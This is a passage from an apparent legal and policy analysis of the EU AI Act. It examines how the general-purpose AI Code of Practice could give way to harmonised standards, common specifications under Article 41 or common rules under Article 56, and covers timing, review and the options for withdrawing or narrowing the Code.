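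The Official Journal date is therefore the better choice. It is the same in every member state, and the AI Office can complete the suitability assessment from recital 117 during the Commission's review. The provider would be able to rely on the standard from the day it could no longer rely on the Code.

Even so, a provider can use the new route only if it already complies with the standard. Companies that wanted to follow EN 18286 had about three months to study the final text, but they did not know when it would take effect. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reported only that the reference was expected "later in 2026". According to Ingenieros.es, the Commission announced the reference on 19 October. Digital Policy Alert says it had taken effect five days earlier. This did no harm for high-risk systems, because the main duties did not yet apply. But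 model providers already have binding duties, and a company halfway through a long evaluation cannot switch methods in a day.

When a new edition of a product standard replaces an old one, the Commission often keeps both references in force for a while. Article 55(2) does not provide for such an overlap between a code and a standard. The Commission could create a similar overlap by announcing in advance that it will accept adherence to the Code as adequate for another year, or for any evaluation that began before the standard's reference appeared. The announcement would not bind a court, but it would settle most cases because the Commission is the only supervisor of these models.

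### Reviewing the Code as standards emerge

Under Article 56(8), the AI Office must "as appropriate" encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of codes, "in particular in light of emerging standards". It must also assist in assessing available standards. The July 2026 amendments moved the adequacy assessment from the AI Office to the Commission but left both tasks with the AI Office.

This paragraph also helps with the dispute over "until". If the first standard ended the Code for every duty, there would be little reason to adapt the Code to standards. Supporters of the all-or-nothing reading could answer that "emerging" means standards still in preparation, so the review happens before the Code lapses. That is possible, but few people would revise the Code in light of a standard that was about to replace all of it.

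The duty is weak because the AI Office only has to encourage a review. The Act sets no deadline for completing one and does not specify who should do the rewriting. The 13 experts who wrote the Code were unpaid and might not want to do it again. Recital 116 lets the AI Office consult the scientific panel, industry and civil society, as it could for the original. Any new version would need a new adequacy assessment from the Commission, and each signatory could decide whether to sign it.

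The Code is expected to be reviewed at least every two years, so the first review should take place by July 2027 and the second by July 2029. A model standard developed at the pace of EN 18286 could arrive in June 2030, when the Code could be in its third version. The first review will almost certainly happen without a model standard, and perhaps even without a request for one. Reviewers can still use the guidance that NIST and the NAAIMES network have published on automated tests.

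Reviews on a fixed two-year schedule could also come at the wrong time. If they took place in mid-2029 and mid-2031, the Code might contradict a standard from June 2030 for a year. The public enquiry would be a better trigger for an extra review, because the draft is then complete enough to compare with the Code. For EN 18286, about a year passed between the start of the enquiry and the publication of the reference. The experts wrote the entire Code in a little over nine months, so a year should be enough to adapt it.

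### Withdraw it, narrow it or keep it as guidance?

Withdrawing the Code completely would make sense only if standards covered all four duties well. The Act contains no procedure for withdrawing a code, but the Commission could publish a negative adequacy assessment, after which signatories could hardly claim to follow an approved code. Withdrawal would give companies one text to follow, but it would also remove much of the detail on matters that a standard is unlikely to settle, such as how a provider should justify its decision to release a model.

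In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) study how the AI Act handles AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals with little human supervision. They find that the Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse, while the Code requires extensive measures against it. They also warn that industry's role in writing standards, together with providers' discretion, could weaken the constraints on agents. If they are right, a standard that closely followed the Act's general wording could satisfy the Commission's request and still contain less protection than the Code.

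The AI Office could instead have the drafters narrow the Code. An evaluation standard would take over the rules on running and reporting tests, and the Code would keep risk tiers, safety margins, the release decision and whatever else the standard left out. Corvus's provider would follow the standard when it counted successful attacks and the Code when it decided whether a 10% success rate was acceptable. This option matches the coverage reading most closely. The drafters would have to be careful with cross-references, since some of the Code's rules, such as those on external evaluators, concern both the quality of a test and the trustworthiness of the decision based on it.

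Keeping the full Code as guidance would take the least work. A standard might require "qualified" evaluators with "adequate" time, and the AI Office could point to the Code's examples, such as 20 business days for adequate time. But the two texts could diverge. A provider with a presumption of conformity could ignore the guidance wherever the standard was clear, even if the guidance described a better test. The Code would then mainly influence companies that wanted to do more than the standard required.

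JTC 21 could also help to preserve the Code's substance by using it as the first draft of the standard. This could happen alongside any of the other outcomes, because drafting takes place years before the standard takes effect. If the drafters adopted the Code's definitions of internal and external validity, providers could keep many of their existing procedures and records. Even a company that had followed the Code for five years might have to reorganise its evaluations if the drafters started from an unrelated text.

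The experts will most likely use parts of the Code in their draft, and the AI Office will then have the Code narrowed to what the standard does not cover. This depends on somebody keeping the Code up to date while the standard is being written. The Commission's study of Commitment 8 suggests that the Commission still considers the Code worth developing. Such work could still be useful if a standard were published, because a checklist of who is responsible for what is close to the kind of process that standards bodies know how to write.

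### Common specifications as a successor

A standard from CEN and CENELEC is not the only possible successor. Under Article 41 the Commission can adopt common specifications for models in an implementing act, if it has requested a harmonised standard for the duties concerned and one of the following has happened:

- no European standards body accepted the request;
- the standards bodies did not deliver by the deadline;
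- the standards they delivered do not sufficiently address fundamental rights;
- the standards do not comply with the request.

A further condition is that no reference to a standard covering those duties has appeared in the Official Journal and the Commission does not expect one within a reasonable period. The Commission must also consult the Act's advisory forum, inform the committee that oversees EU standardisation, and put the text to a vote of member state representatives.

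The Commission has not requested a standard for general-purpose models, so it could use Article 41 today only by arguing that its existing request for AI standards is enough, since CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline in that request. But the Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* refers to high-risk systems and the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. A delay to a standard on, for example, the accuracy of medical software does not show that an attempt to standardise the testing of general-purpose models has failed.

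If the Commission made a new request for a model standard in January 2027 and CEN and CENELEC refused within the one month they have to decide, it could start on common specifications in February. If they accepted a two-year deadline and missed it, the Commission would have to wait until early 2029, and even then it could not act if the standard was nearly finished. The Commission could deliberately set a deadline too short to meet, but member states would see the draft request first, and a provider could later challenge the specifications as a misuse of power.

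A missed deadline does not automatically lead to common specifications either. CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline for high-risk standards, and the legislators responded by postponing the duties.

Providers could still rely on the Code after common specifications were adopted, because Article 55(2) ends that reliance only when a harmonised standard is published. They could choose between the Code, which helps to demonstrate compliance, and the specifications, which give a presumption of conformity. But a provider that did not comply with the specifications would have to justify that its own solution was at least equivalent, whether or not it had signed the Code. Most providers would probably adopt the specifications.

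The Commission could most easily base common specifications on the Code itself, by adapting its appendix on evaluation and adding clearer rules where the Code leaves choices open. The Code's content would then carry a presumption of conformity, which the legislators expressly denied to the Code in July 2026. This would look like a way around their decision. But the member states would have to vote on the specifications, which would give the text more political backing than the Code has now.

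### The dispute over common specifications

Ten sectoral acts in EU product law already provide for common specifications, and the Commission has proposed extending them to sixteen more directives and regulations. It presents them as a fallback that helps companies when standards are late, and as a simplification until the reform of the standardisation system takes effect. Without a standard, many manufacturers have to pay for an outside assessment of their product.

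Kommerskollegium, the Swedish trade agency, worries that common specifications, meant as a fallback, could become a substitute for harmonised standards. It criticises the proposal for setting vague conditions and for not explicitly requiring the Commission to consider harmonised standards first. It also finds it unclear who would help draft common specifications and whether they could reproduce ISO and IEC texts without a copyright dispute. It wants harmonised standards to remain the main instrument and common specifications to be limited to well-defined exceptional cases.

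Some of these objections have little force for AI models, because Article 41 requires the Commission to ask for a standard first, and the Code is free to read and does not depend on an ISO text. The Commission's main argument is also weaker for AI models, because their providers already have the Code and do not have to pay for an outside conformity assessment.

The more serious objection is that no independent body would draft the specifications. The AI Office would probably write them and then supervise the companies that use them, although its experience of supervision should make the rules more practical. CEN and CENELEC have to seek consensus and hold a public enquiry, whereas Article 41 requires the Commission only to consult the advisory forum and put the specifications to a vote of the member states. The Commission could reduce this problem by publishing a draft, inviting comments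 from outside evaluators and saying which ones it rejected, as the Code's chairs partly did when they published three drafts.

### Common rules under Article 56

Binding common rules under Article 56(9) could also replace the Code, but only if the Commission's power to adopt them did not expire on 2 August 2025. Recital 117 suggests that it did, because the time limit comes before both conditions for using the power, which are that the code is unfinished or that it is inadequate. On this reading, the Commission had to find the Code inadequate by that date.

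The 2026 amendments slightly support the view that the power in Article 56(9) has lapsed. In Article 50(7), the European Parliament and Council allowed the Commission to adopt common rules at any time if it deems a code for labelling AI-generated content inadequate. They did not give it the same open-ended power for model codes. If the power in Article 56(9) has lapsed, a negative assessment of the Code would leave providers without an approved code and the Commission without a quick way to replace it. The Commission would have to request a standard, and could adopt common specifications only if that request failed.
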